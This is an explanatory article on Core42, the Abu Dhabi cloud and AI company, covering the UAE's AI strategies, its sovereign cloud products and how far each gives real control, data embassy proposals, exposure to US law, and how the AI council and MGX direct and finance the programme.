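# Core42, sovereign AI and the UAE's national AI ambitions

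## Core42's origins and its place in the UAE's AI strategy

Core42 is a cloud computing and artificial intelligence company in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates. It rents out computing power, including the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and sells access to the models themselves. Its customers are governments and businesses, especially closely regulated ones such as banks and hospitals. Core42 belongs to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI holding group founded in 2018, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Outside investors in G42 have included the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024.

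Core42 markets most of its products as "sovereign". Sovereign AI is AI that a state can run under its own law and control, and a sovereign cloud is rented computing with added controls over where data is stored, who can access it and whose law applies. Sellers and critics disagree about how much control the term requires. The disagreement matters in practice in the UAE because Core42 builds its sovereign products largely on American chips and software.

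### The company

G42 launched Core42 on 16 October 2023 at Gitex Global, a technology fair in Dubai, by merging three of its businesses. Cabral (2023), in *Gitex*, identified them as G42 Cloud, the research and development arm Inception, and Injazat, an information technology unit that had come to G42 from Mubadala in 2020. Inception brought Jais, the best-known product of the three, an Arabic large language model it had released with partners two months earlier. In its founding announcement, G42 said the new company would carry out the UAE's "digital transformation agenda" at home and lead the export of the resulting technology to foreign companies and governments.

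G42 partly reversed the merger within a year or so, re-establishing Inception as a separate company in 2024. Inception kept the Jais models. That left Core42 as mainly a cloud and computing business, though it still sells access to other developers' models.

Core42 says it has more than 500 enterprise and government clients, more than 1,100 AI and cloud specialists, and operations in five regions of the world. It gives no date for these figures and does not say how many of the clients are public bodies. Outside checks are scarce. *Core42/G42*, an entry by Jordan Nanos, Daniel Nishball and Dylan Patel in the research firm SemiAnalysis's ratings of AI computing providers, lists the company among services they could not yet verify, because they had not managed to get access to a Core42 cluster. Most public descriptions of Core42's performance therefore come from the company or its partners,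 though the listing is not a finding against it.

The customers Core42 has named give a better idea of its business than the totals do. Much of its demand at home comes from the state and state-owned companies. Microsoft (2024) announced that First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's largest, would move its data centre to Microsoft's Azure cloud and use Core42's controls on top of it. The UAE's central bank followed in February 2026 with a plan for a shared cloud for the financial sector. Channel Post MEA's *Core42 and Solutions+ Partner to Build Sovereign AI Infrastructure Across Mubadala Group* describes a May 2026 deal in which Core42 signed up Solutions+ to supply AI infrastructure to companies in the Mubadala group.

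Core42's export business has grown too. In May 2026, the company announced that it had arranged $550 million of trade finance from HSBC for computing in the United States and Europe. Zawya reported that $240 million came in February and $310 million in May. It also reported that Core42 had put its European headquarters in Dublin and had projects under way in Italy and France.

Core42's first chief executive was Kiril Evtimov, who was also G42's chief technology officer. According to EnterpriseAM's *Taqa appoints Adrian Kershaw as CFO + Core42 appoints interim CEO*, he was to step down at the end of 2025 and be replaced on an interim basis by Talal Al Kaissi, a former head of G42 Cloud. Al Kaissi was still interim chief executive in January 2026, according to AAP's *G42 Introduces Digital Embassies and Greenshield to Make AI Sovereignty Portable*, and at the end of March, but the company had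 dropped "interim" from his title by May. He has also served as G42's chief global affairs officer, in charge of the group's dealings abroad. In March 2026 Core42 hired Sherif Tawfik as chief business officer. He had spent more than 25 years at Microsoft, where he managed the partnership with G42.

### The federal strategy and its need for computing

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, and two separate AI programmes affect Core42's business. One belongs to the federal government, whose prime minister is Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the ruler of Dubai, and the other to the emirate of Abu Dhabi. Officials describe both in similar language, so people can easily credit one government with the other's targets or money.

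The federal programme came first. The government launched it in October 2017, according to its *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, and appointed Omar Al Olama minister of state for AI. The full text, *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, commits the country to becoming one of the leading nations in AI by 2031 and estimates that this could add up to AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) in output. The ministry's analysts reached this upper limit by assuming that every industry would automate as much of its work as existing technology allowed.

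The strategy has eight objectives:

1. build a reputation as a destination for AI;
2. use AI in priority sectors, among them energy, transport, tourism, healthcare and cybersecurity;
3. develop a local ecosystem of AI companies;
4. adopt AI in government services;
5. attract and train talent;
6. bring research to bear on industry;
7. provide data and supporting infrastructure;
8. ensure good governance and regulation.

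Several of these, such as a branding campaign, a training course or a review of regulation, do not need a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The case for domestic computing is strongest for government services and healthcare, where the systems process citizens' files and patients' records. If the state insists that such records stay in the country, the machines that process them have to be there too. Research has a different need, because training a large model takes many chips for weeks or months. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi trains its frontier models on Core42's cloud, according to Core42's *Press Releases*.

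Yet the ministry set no goal for chips or computing capacity, even under the objective for infrastructure, which focused on data. The UAE had published 537 open datasets, against 1,280 in Turkey and more than 10,000 in Canada, and the ministry wanted a data-sharing programme and a secure store to go with it. The omission is hardly surprising, since this was about 2018, before large language models made computing capacity a national preoccupation. The link between the 2031 strategy and Core42's data halls came later. Core42 made it explicit in July 2026, when it launched a joint service with the telecoms operator e& UAE and presented it as building on the strategy. In the same announcement, Core42 (2026) acknowledged that companies in the UAE still found it difficult to get large-scale local access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Core42 sells GPU time and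 so has an interest in describing a shortage, but the admission is still awkward nearly nine years into a national AI strategy.

Federal plans now call for much more computing than the original text did. In April 2026 the Cabinet decided to move 50% of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, the Dubai Media Office reported. Agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks by itself. For example, it could check a file, decide on a renewal and issue it, while a chatbot would only answer a question about it. In May ministers approved a first list of services and a plan to train 80,000 federal employees, according to the Dubai Media Office. A month later they merged three federal offices into a new AI and Data Authority under Al Olama. The authority reports to the Cabinet and will now lead the national strategy, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid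 approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*.

None of this has the force of a statute on AI. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) compares the strategies of six Gulf countries and finds "soft regulation" in all six, meaning top-down national plans and ethical principles with few binding rules. It credits this approach with speeding up innovation but raises the concern that nobody can enforce the principles. The speed is a commercial advantage for a cloud company, because the leaders who set the strategy can also decide what the government buys.

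### Abu Dhabi's own programme

Abu Dhabi, which has its own government and budget, launched the Abu Dhabi Government Digital Strategy 2025-2027 in January 2025, with AED 13 billion (about $3.5 billion) to spend over three years. The Department of Government Enablement, which manages the emirate's administrative reform, is in charge of the strategy. Its stated aim is to make Abu Dhabi the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027, meaning one that builds AI into the way it runs instead of adding it to existing services. The department's *Abu Dhabi to be the world's first fully AI-native government* lists the targets: all government operations on sovereign cloud, all processes digital and automated, and more than 200 AI systems at work in public services.

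The sovereign cloud target led to a contract for Core42 on 18 March 2025, when the emirate signed a multi-year agreement with Core42 and Microsoft. The Department of Government Enablement (2025) said the three would create a single cloud environment with capacity for more than 11 million digital interactions a day between government bodies, residents and businesses. Microsoft supplies the underlying Azure cloud, and Core42 adds software that enforces the emirate's rules. The parties did not announce a price.

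On 8 January 2026 the Department of Government Enablement (2026) published the strategy's first-year results, most of which concern TAMM, the emirate's app for public services. It reported that TAMM had 3.8 million users, in an emirate of a little over 4.1 million people, and offered more than 1,150 services. It also said that AI resolved 95% of requests, that conversational AI had completed more than 1.9 million cases, and that 95% of public employees had finished AI training. These numbers are substantial if accurate, but the department did not explain what counts as a request or as resolving one, and no outside body appears to have checked them. They also measure something different from the strategy's targets.

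| Target for 2027 | Results reported in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| All government processes digital and automated | No percentage; goal restated as "end-to-end digitisation" |
| All government operations on sovereign cloud | No percentage; partnerships with Microsoft and G42 "brought sovereign cloud capability to scale" |
| More than 200 AI systems in public services | No count of systems in use; goal restated |
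| AED 24 billion added to GDP and more than 5,000 jobs | No outcome; projection restated |

The change of wording in the top row matters because a process can be digital from end to end and still need a civil servant to approve each step, so digitising everything is easier than automating everything. Wesam Lootah, who runs digital government at the department, went further in July 2026. He said in Fast Company Middle East's *Inside Abu Dhabi's race to build an AI-native government* that some services intentionally keep a human touch and that the goal for 2027 is to build the foundation for a government that anticipates what residents need. He also repeated the 95% figure and said the programme saves users and businesses 54 million hours a year. His position is sensible as policy, since few people would want a machine to make the final decision on a disability benefit. But it leaves no clear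 way to test whether the original 100% target has been met, and the deadline is at most a year away.

Core42 shares this market with other suppliers. The emirate opened a government data centre with e&, the parent of Core42's partner in the GPU service. It also made Microsoft's Copilot standard across its departments, on licences that the Department of Government Enablement says keep all AI processing inside the UAE. In February, the Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced a partnership with Inception, formerly part of Core42, to provide AI tools for procurement and personnel.

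The Abu Dhabi organisations divide the work fairly clearly. Khazna, another G42 company, builds and runs the data centres, and Core42 runs the cloud and computing inside them. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre, and MBZUAI develop models, and Inception turns models into applications. These roles do shift, however. In September 2026 Core42 and the institute agreed to work together on cybersecurity and locally developed tools for digital sovereignty, according to Telecompaper's *Core42 and TII partner on sovereign cloud and AI security*.

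### Four layers of sovereignty

Lootah said that TAMM's data sits on sovereign cloud within the UAE's borders and that this places it "entirely under our legal jurisdiction". Data in Abu Dhabi is subject to the law there, but its location does not guarantee exclusive jurisdiction, because a foreign company that helps run the system also answers to the law of its own country. It helps to divide sovereignty into four layers, since a government can have more control over some than others.

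- Data residency is the requirement to store and process data inside a given country. It is the easiest layer to specify in a contract and to check.
- Legal jurisdiction concerns whose courts and agencies can compel someone to hand over data or shut off a service. It depends on the nationality of the companies involved as well as on the location of the servers.
- Operational control is the power to administer a system day to day: who on the staff has access, who holds the encryption keys, who installs updates and who can switch the system off.
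- Supply dependence is reliance on foreign chips, software or models that their makers or governments could withhold.

Mohammed Retmi, the vice president in charge of Core42's Azure-based cloud, uses a similar scheme in *How Core42 is powering digital sovereignty in the UAE*, an article from Fast Company Middle East's paid-content studio. He distinguishes data, operational, technology and financial sovereignty, with financial sovereignty in place of the legal category in the list above. He also said that customers tended to find ordinary Azure's sovereignty lacking "mainly around data", and that many of them label everything top secret when little of it is.

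Retmi has a point, because some layers matter more for some kinds of work than for others. A government may need only data residency and a decent contract to renew trade licences. State secrets require more, and Core42 wants that business too. In September 2026 it agreed with the UAE Cyber Security Council to develop a cloud for Secret and Top-Secret government work, according to The Datatech Times' *Core42 and UAE Cyber Security Council sign sovereign AI cloud MoU* (2026). A government that puts its secrets on such a system has to know who can open it, who can turn it off, and whether it could keep buying the parts if relations with the supplier's government went bad. For the most advanced chips, that government is the United States, which controls their export.

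## How Core42's sovereign cloud works and who controls it

Core42 sells two sovereign clouds for data of different sensitivity. The UAE classifies government data as open, confidential, secret or top secret. For open and confidential data, Core42 recommends its Sovereign Public Cloud, which runs on Microsoft's Azure. For secret and top secret data, it recommends Signature Private Cloud, which runs in data centres that G42 owns. Core42 also rents out AI chips through its AI Cloud and gives access to AI models through a service called Compass. The four services give customers very different amounts of control, though Core42 calls them all sovereign.

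### Azure with Insight on top

Azure is a public cloud: many customers rent storage, computing power and ready-made software in data centres that Microsoft runs, some of them in the UAE. Core42's own contribution is Insight, an application that checks whether a customer's part of Azure complies with UAE rules. Moving to the service takes roughly five steps:

1. The customer classifies its data and decides which systems can go on a public cloud.
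2. Core42 prepares an area of Azure for them, using templates with preset limits that should keep the data in the UAE.
3. The customer moves its systems in and encrypts the data. Core42 offers an external hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the customer's encryption keys outside Azure.
4. Insight compares the customer's settings with more than 200 technical controls, which Core42 drew from national policies such as the one on cloud security.
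5. Insight scores the result, ranks the problems by severity and suggests fixes. It also produces reports for auditors.

If an employee mistakenly set up a patient database in a European data centre, for example, Insight should flag it quickly, whereas a yearly audit might miss it for months. Core42 (2026) argues that this continuous checking makes sovereignty measurable. But the score measures how well the customer has configured the systems it rents. Microsoft still runs the underlying layer, and a perfect score would not change which country's courts can issue orders to Microsoft.

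Encryption does more to limit Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *Data controls*, Azure by default encrypts stored data with keys it generates and maintains, though many services also accept keys that the customer manages. If the keys are kept in a device outside Azure, Microsoft cannot by itself read the files it holds. The protection is weaker while data is in use, because software usually has to decrypt data to process it. Core42 also lists Azure's confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory during processing, but does not specify which services use it. Azure's Customer Lockbox also requires the customer's approval before Microsoft's support staff can gain access, according to the training guide *Sovereign Public Cloud*.

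Microsoft (2025) and Core42 argued for this design in a white paper that May, *Balancing Innovation and Compliance in the AI Era*. They argue that older sovereign clouds, which were private and often cut off from the internet, gave customers control but kept new technology from them, and that a public cloud with local controls would give them both. According to Core42's summary, *Balancing Innovation and Compliance in the AI Era* (2026), the paper compares the two types of cloud, includes a guide to migration and covers uses in banking, government, healthcare and oil and gas. The summary also cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC that world spending on sovereign cloud will grow from $133 billion in 2024 to $259 billion by 2027.

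The paper is partly sales material. The companies' public accounts of it leave out most of what a cautious buyer would want to know, including who runs the external key device, which Microsoft employees can administer the platform, how Microsoft would respond to a US court order for UAE data, and how long a customer could keep working if Microsoft withdrew.

### Signature Private Cloud

Adrian Hobbs, Core42's chief technology officer, wrote in the Gulf News article *With AI and data explosion, creating 'sovereign cloud' is the key* that Core42's controls give the public cloud "the same level of assurance" as the private one. But Core42 also advises keeping secret data off the public cloud, which is hard to reconcile with his claim.

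Signature differs mainly in who operates it. According to Core42's *Signature Private Cloud*, the staff are security-cleared and work inside the UAE, nobody can administer the system from abroad, and the encryption keys stay in the country. The system spans three groups of data centres, linked by G42's own fibre, so that one can fail without stopping the service. Customers choose between three versions. The connected version is a shared cloud for sensitive systems that need the internet. The restricted version, for secret data, allows a few controlled links, and the air-gapped version, for top secret work, has no outside connection.

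Core42 also claims that Signature has no "proprietary or foreign-controlled software in the critical path". Yet the platform uses OpenStack software from Red Hat, an American company, which has announced that its OpenShift and AI products form the foundation of Core42's private cloud. The claim still has some substance because this software is open source, so anyone may inspect, copy and change the code. If Red Hat stopped supplying Core42, the existing system would keep running, but Core42 would lose tested updates and expert support and would need enough engineers of its own to find and fix security flaws. The hardware comes from Nvidia, AMD and Dell, and chips like Nvidia's need low-level software that only their maker can fully maintain.

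Signature is also a new product. A Core42 executive told Ahmad of Gulf Today in October 2025 that it was still in "customer preview". The September 2026 agreement with the UAE Cyber Security Council was to develop a cloud for classified work, which suggests that the most secret tier is not finished. Core42 is also building a version to keep essential services running during a national emergency.

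### AI Cloud, Buffalo and Compass

Core42's AI Cloud offers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, which gives the company some protection if one supplier runs short or raises its prices. Because all four suppliers are American, the range offers little protection against an American export ban.

In April 2026 Core42 said its AI Cloud had more than 86,000 GPUs in "sovereign data centers" in the United States, the UAE and the European Union. It did not break the total down by country. One of the largest known sites is in Buffalo, New York. Core42 expanded that site from 18 to 60 megawatts in June 2026. AI sites are usually compared in megawatts, which measure how much electricity a data centre can draw. Buffalo also houses Maximus-01, a supercomputer with AMD chips. It ranked among the world's 20 fastest supercomputers in November 2025.

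Building in Buffalo makes commercial sense because Core42 can install American chips there without exporting them. But machines in New York are subject to American law no matter who owns them. A UAE ministry whose records have to stay in the country can use only whatever AI Cloud capacity Core42 has there.

Compass gives customers a single connection to more than 50 AI models, so they can change models without rebuilding their software. Core42 guarantees 99.5% uptime, which allows for about 44 hours of downtime a year. For control, it matters more whether a model is open-weight or closed. Core42 offers two open-weight models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B. OpenAI has published their weights, the numbers that make up each model, so Core42 can run its own copies on its own machines and OpenAI cannot take them back. With a closed model, the developer or its cloud partner keeps the only copies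 and can cut a customer off.

In December 2026 Core42 presented a successor, Compass One, at the Gitex Global fair. It is meant to make such choices automatically. According to Al Bayan's *«كور 42» تكشف عن منصة «Compass One» خلال «جيتكس جلوبال»* (2026), a customer will set rules on which models may process its data and where. For each request, the platform will then pick a model, a cloud and a type of chip, weighing the rules against cost, speed and the nature of the task, and record its reasons. For instance, it might send a hospital's question about a named patient to an open-weight model on Signature, and a request to draft a public leaflet to a stronger model on Azure.

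Compass One must recognise a sensitive request to send it to the right cloud. If a doctor mentioned a patient's illness halfway through an otherwise routine question and Compass One missed it, the record would go to the wrong cloud. Core42 gave no error rate with the announcement. It also built the platform with a team of Microsoft engineers, so the platform is not purely local.

### Digital Embassies and Greenshield

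Keeping all data inside one country is also risky. In March 2026 drones hit Amazon Web Services data centres in the region, and airports stopped operating and the stock market shut, according to Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*. A government can protect itself by keeping copies abroad, but these would normally come under the host country's law. A data embassy is an agreement in which the host accepts that the owner's law governs the data. Estonia signed the first with Luxembourg in 2017, years after cyberattacks had knocked out its banks and government websites, and Monaco followed in 2021.

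In January 2026, G42 proposed a commercial version with two parts, in an announcement carried by AAP. Digital Embassies are agreements between governments on whose law applies to data and systems held abroad. Greenshield, which Core42 runs, is a common set of technical controls over identity, access, security and auditing that stays with a system when it moves between data centres. If a foreign government stored its tax records in Abu Dhabi, the agreement would keep UAE authorities from demanding them, and Greenshield would restrict access to people the foreign government had approved.

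G42's digital embassy proposal would also help it fill its data centres. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reported that the company was pitching the plan as a hedge against disasters and cybercrime, and as a cheaper option for countries where land and energy cost more.

No government appears to have signed a Digital Embassy agreement by early December 2026. India came closest. During a presidential visit in January, the Indian and UAE leaders told their teams to "explore the possibility" of one, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement*. G42 has signed other deals abroad, but these concern infrastructure inside the partner country. In February, G42 (2026) announced an agreement with a Vietnamese business consortium for infrastructure in Vietnam, where Vietnamese law applies anyway. In October, it signed initial pacts to explore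 AI infrastructure in Greece (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE's G42 signs pacts to explore AI infrastructure in Greece*).

No court appears to have tested the arrangement either. The hardest case would probably involve a third country. An agreement between India and the UAE, for example, would not bind the United States. G42 says Greenshield can use Microsoft's cloud and Core42's clusters in North America, and an American court could have a claim to jurisdiction over both. Technical controls could make the court's orders harder to carry out, but the orders would still stand.

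### The reach of American law

The law that worries foreign governments most is the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018 during a dispute over emails that Microsoft had stored in Ireland. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's *بياناتك ليست بعيدة عن يد واشنطن.. حتى لو مخزنة خارج أمريكا* (2026) explains that American authorities can compel a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its possession or control, wherever the data is stored. They still need a proper legal order, and the type depends on the information they want, so the Act does not give them unrestricted access to Azure servers.

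The US government is defending the law. TechCentral's *US pushes back* (2026) reported that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told American diplomats in November 2026 to push back against foreign concerns about the Act. Rubio's cable criticised a French security certificate for cloud services, among other measures. French officials say the certificate is meant to stop anyone seizing European data outside a European legal process. Washington complains that such rules could shut American companies out of sensitive contracts. Abu Dhabi, by contrast, chose an American company to supply the main cloud for its government.

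Signature avoids most of this problem because no American company operates it. But Core42 does business in New York, which might give American courts some authority over it. It is unclear whether that authority would extend to records in Abu Dhabi. If Core42 became a US company, which is one of the ways it could keep receiving advanced chips after April 2027, the courts' authority would be much stronger.

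### An illustrative case: a health department's assistant

Suppose a health department in the UAE sets up an AI assistant to summarise patients' records before appointments. The department stores the records on Core42's Azure-based cloud, keeps its encryption keys in an external device and uses a closed American model that Microsoft hosts. This example is invented, but M42, an Abu Dhabi healthcare company, does use Core42's Azure-based cloud.

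| Part of the system | Who controls it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Microsoft, in data centres in the UAE | Microsoft, or UAE authorities |
| Administrator access | The department for its own accounts, Microsoft for the platform | The department or Microsoft |
| Encryption keys | Whoever runs the external device, ideally the department | The key holder, by withdrawing the keys |
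| Updates | Microsoft for Azure, Core42 for Insight | Microsoft or Core42 |
| The model | Its developer and Microsoft | Either company, possibly on US orders |
| Replacement chips | Microsoft, which buys them for Azure | The chip makers or the US government |

The encryption keys are the department's strongest protection. If an American court ordered Microsoft to hand over the stored records, Microsoft could supply only encrypted files, provided it had no access to the key device. But the assistant can summarise a record only after it is decrypted, so readable text passes through Microsoft's systems unless confidential computing covers every step. The keys also let the department lock everyone out, including itself, but they can't prevent Microsoft from switching off the service.

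A shutdown may be unlikely, since Microsoft would lose the trust of every government that buys from it, but foreign governments are still considering the possibility. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*, Rubio told diplomats in July 2026 to rebut talk of an American "kill switch", after the Trump administration's efforts to control AI companies' models caused a backlash abroad.

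The department could move the assistant to Signature and use an open-weight model. Core42 would run the storage and the platform, the keys would stay in the country, and no developer could withdraw the model. But the department would lose Azure's wider range of services and any closed model that did the job better. It would also depend on Core42 instead of Microsoft, and patients may want to know how much access that gives a group chaired by the national security adviser.

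The United States would still decide whether replacement chips could be exported to the UAE. G42 gives US partners "continuous, verifiable visibility" over the American AI chips in the UAE, according to the UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships*. The embassy was describing a check on hardware, not on patients' data, but this is an unusual condition for a sovereign system. An export ban would do little harm at first, because installed chips keep working for years. The assistant would keep running, but it would fall behind newer systems and eventually run short of working parts.

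The Azure version is not fully sovereign, because it is subject to American as well as UAE law and the state could not run it without Microsoft. "Locally hosted and supervised" would be a fairer description. Core42 has recently used the name "Sovereign Enabled Public Cloud", which is a little more modest. The Signature version comes much closer to full sovereignty, at least until its hardware needs replacing.

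### Sovereignty as a product

Some critics object to selling sovereignty at all. Yew, Creasey and colleagues argue in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) that companies selling "sovereign" clouds and models get to decide what the word means. They compare this with the concessions that Middle Eastern states granted to American and British oil companies in the twentieth century, which gave the companies exclusive rights over land and weakened the states' control of their territory. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, since oil companies came to buy a resource and AI companies come to sell one.

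Nighat Nighat of the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, makes a similar case against data embassies in Internet Policy Review. Even Estonia's data embassy relied on Microsoft and other private suppliers, and Saudi Arabia and Bahrain now offer to host other countries' data as a business. The UAE does too, which makes Core42 an odd case for the oil comparison. Core42 buys American technology, then sells sovereign cloud services to other governments. A country that bought Greenshield could end up depending on both Abu Dhabi and Washington.

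Core42 replies that customers should not have to choose between control and advanced AI. Sherif Tawfik, its chief business officer, said at the launch of Compass One that organisations should be free to adopt new models without giving up their digital sovereignty. *Microsoft & Core42 Unveil Blueprint for UAE's Sovereign AI Cloud Future* (Ranjan, 2025) quotes him making much the same argument when he was a Microsoft executive promoting the white paper. For most public services he has a good case. A health department that refused every foreign product would probably get a worse assistant, and might well run it less securely than Microsoft would. But the trade-off remains even when software makes the choice, because each time Compass One sends a request to a closed model on Azure, the customer gets a more capable system and gives up some control over it.

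Yew and colleagues recommend measuring how much technology passes to the buyer, a more useful test than the label. Core42 owns Insight and wrote the software that manages Signature, and its agreement with the Technology Innovation Institute could add security tools made in the UAE. Azure, the closed American models and the chips still belong to other companies.

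## How Sheikh Tahnoon, the AI council and MGX direct and finance the programme

In January 2024, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed created the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (the AI council) to direct Abu Dhabi's AI policy. He is president of the UAE but created the council as ruler of Abu Dhabi, so it belongs to the emirate and not to the federation. The Abu Dhabi Media Office announced that the council would develop and carry out policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Law Establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* adds that the council draws up financing plans, sets investment priorities and can start projects itself. Many governments would split that work between a ministry, a treasury and an investment agency.

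The council started with six members and has had eleven since October 2025, when the ruler issued a resolution that the Abu Dhabi Media Office published. The members' other jobs link the council closely to Core42's owner, financiers and customers. Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council* (2025) lists most of these jobs.

| Council member | Other posts |
|---|---|
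| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairman | National security adviser; chairman of G42 and MGX |
| Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, vice-chairman | Crown prince; head of Abu Dhabi's Executive Council |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak, secretary general | Chief executive of Mubadala; vice-chairman of MGX |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | Chairman of Abu Dhabi's finance department and of e&; MGX board member |
| Peng Xiao | Chief executive of G42; MGX board member |
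| Ahmed Al Kuttab | Chairman of the Department of Government Enablement, a Core42 customer |
| Faisal Al Bannai | Head of the state research council; chairman of the defence group EDGE |
| Humaid Abushibs | President of the UAE Accountability Authority |

### From a decision to a data centre

MGX, the Abu Dhabi AI investment firm, invests in support of the council's policy. The council announced MGX's creation on 11 March 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as "foundational partners", according to the UAE Embassy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). MGX later invested in Khazna, which builds the data centres that Core42 uses.

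Each of these links is on the public record, but no published document traces a single decision through all of them. The link between the council and Core42 in particular is an inference. At its meeting on 6 October 2026, the council reviewed the joint UAE-US AI campus, open-source models and the emirate's plan for an AI-native government. The state news agency's account, carried by Al Bayan, called the council Abu Dhabi's highest authority for AI projects and investment but did not mention Core42. The best evidence of a connection is that Peng Xiao, who runs Core42's parent company, has sat on the council since it began.

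Thirteen days after that council meeting, Sheikh Tahnoon chaired a meeting of MGX's board. Al Bayan listed Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi and Peng Xiao among those present, all of whom had also attended the council meeting.

### Sheikh Tahnoon's posts

Sheikh Tahnoon is the president's brother. Five of his public posts bear on Core42:

- **National security adviser.** This is a federal post. He advises the president on security and deals with foreign governments, which gives him influence over which suppliers the state trusts. His formal powers over technology companies are unclear.
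- **Deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi.** He can act for the ruler in the emirate's affairs. The post gives him seniority, but his specific authority over AI comes from the council.
- **Chairman of the AI council.** He leads the body that sets policy and investment priorities, and he can make some appointments. In February 2025 he replaced the board of trustees of MBZUAI, the AI university. Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute Board of Trustees* (2025) lists Al Mubarak as the new chairman and Peng Xiao as a member.
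- **Chairman of MGX.** He leads the board that examines its investments. In September 2025 he "reviewed and endorsed" several large ones, according to Khan, in *Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX board meeting and reviews OpenAI and Altera deals*. Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, who came from Mubadala, runs the firm as chief executive.
- **Chairman of G42.** He leads the board to which Peng Xiao answers. Boards normally decide strategy, senior appointments and large spending, and leave individual contracts to executives.

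Together these posts give him a say in policy, capital and the companies that carry out the programme. They are not evidence that he personally made any particular decision about Core42.

### MGX's money

Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and the firm aims to manage more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). It invests in infrastructure, semiconductors and "core technologies" such as models, software and robotics, according to Middle East AI News' *MGX closes near-$50 billion raise for AI bets*.

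The $100 billion target covers everything MGX manages. Its first fund for outside investors, Fund I, closed in mid-2026 with $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion above its target. Investors pay their commitments when the manager asks, so MGX did not receive all the money at once. The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* reported that investors came from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. They included pension funds and other Gulf states' sovereign funds. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) described the raise as a change for an emirate that had long invested its own oil money abroad.

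Fund I had invested in 14 companies when it closed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* names six of them: OpenAI, SpaceX, Binance, TikTok, Khazna and the North American business of Vantage Data Centers. Only Khazna has an obvious role in building the UAE's own computing capacity. On this evidence, MGX is mainly buying stakes in AI companies abroad, which could be very profitable for Abu Dhabi without adding computing capacity at home.

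MGX's stakes in AI developers have attracted the most attention. MGX helped lead OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, the fifth time it had added to its original investment, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026). It also joined a $20 billion round for Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. It helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion round at a valuation of $380 billion, joined a $65 billion round at $965 billion and bought more shares when the company went public in November 2026. The round totals include other investors' money. An MGX spokesperson put the unrealised gain on Anthropic at about $20 billion on the first day of trading (Varghese, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, 2026), but Anthropic's share price has swung widely since.

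Two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, MGX disclosed that it had joined a $5 billion round for Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind. With partners, it has also completed the purchase of Aligned Data Centers, an American operator valued at about $40 billion, and committed another $5 billion to expand it. Sharjah 24 reported that MGX's portfolio companies expected to have contracts for more than 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. That figure covers companies in several countries, so it is a poor guide to how much computing the UAE will have.

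### What a minority stake buys

MGX has not given the size of its Anthropic stake alongside the $20 billion gain, but the stake must be worth at least that much. The Associated Press valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion at the first day's closing price, so MGX owned at least 1.1% of it. The actual stake is larger because its value also includes what MGX paid.

A stake of that kind entitles its owner to a share of the gains, and anything more depends on what the investor negotiates. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic before the listing, under a contract that capped its holding at 15%, according to Fortune (2026). The New York Times reported in 2025 that Google's stake carried no votes and no board seat. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, by contrast, came with a seat on G42's board for Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and an agreement that G42 would run its AI applications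 on Azure.

There is no sign that MGX's stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI give it copies of their models or guaranteed access to them for Core42's customers. The stakes also do not exempt it from American export law. If the US government told both developers to stop serving the UAE, MGX could complain as a shareholder but could not overrule the order, and its stakes might lose value. Companies that want guaranteed access usually put it in a contract. In France, for example, MGX is developing data centres with the French AI company Mistral and the state investment bank Bpifrance, and Mistral gets priority access to the computing capacity.

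Holding shares in three rival developers makes financial sense because Abu Dhabi profits if any of them does very well. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), these stakes gave the UAE the largest private-market exposure to the AI race of any Gulf state. MGX's managers also get to know the companies' leaders, which may help when G42 wants a partner. But the stakes do not in themselves give Abu Dhabi control over what the industry supplies.

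### How Core42 pays for its computing

Core42 has raised money separately, arranging $550 million of trade finance with HSBC in 2026. In trade finance, a bank typically pays or guarantees a supplier's bill and the buyer repays the bank later. This suits a company that rents out chips, since it can install them and start charging customers before it has paid for them in full. HSBC does not get a share of the company, but Core42 has to repay the money even if the chips sit idle or a newer generation makes them worth less.

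Because the money was for computing abroad, it expanded Core42's business without directly adding capacity in the UAE.

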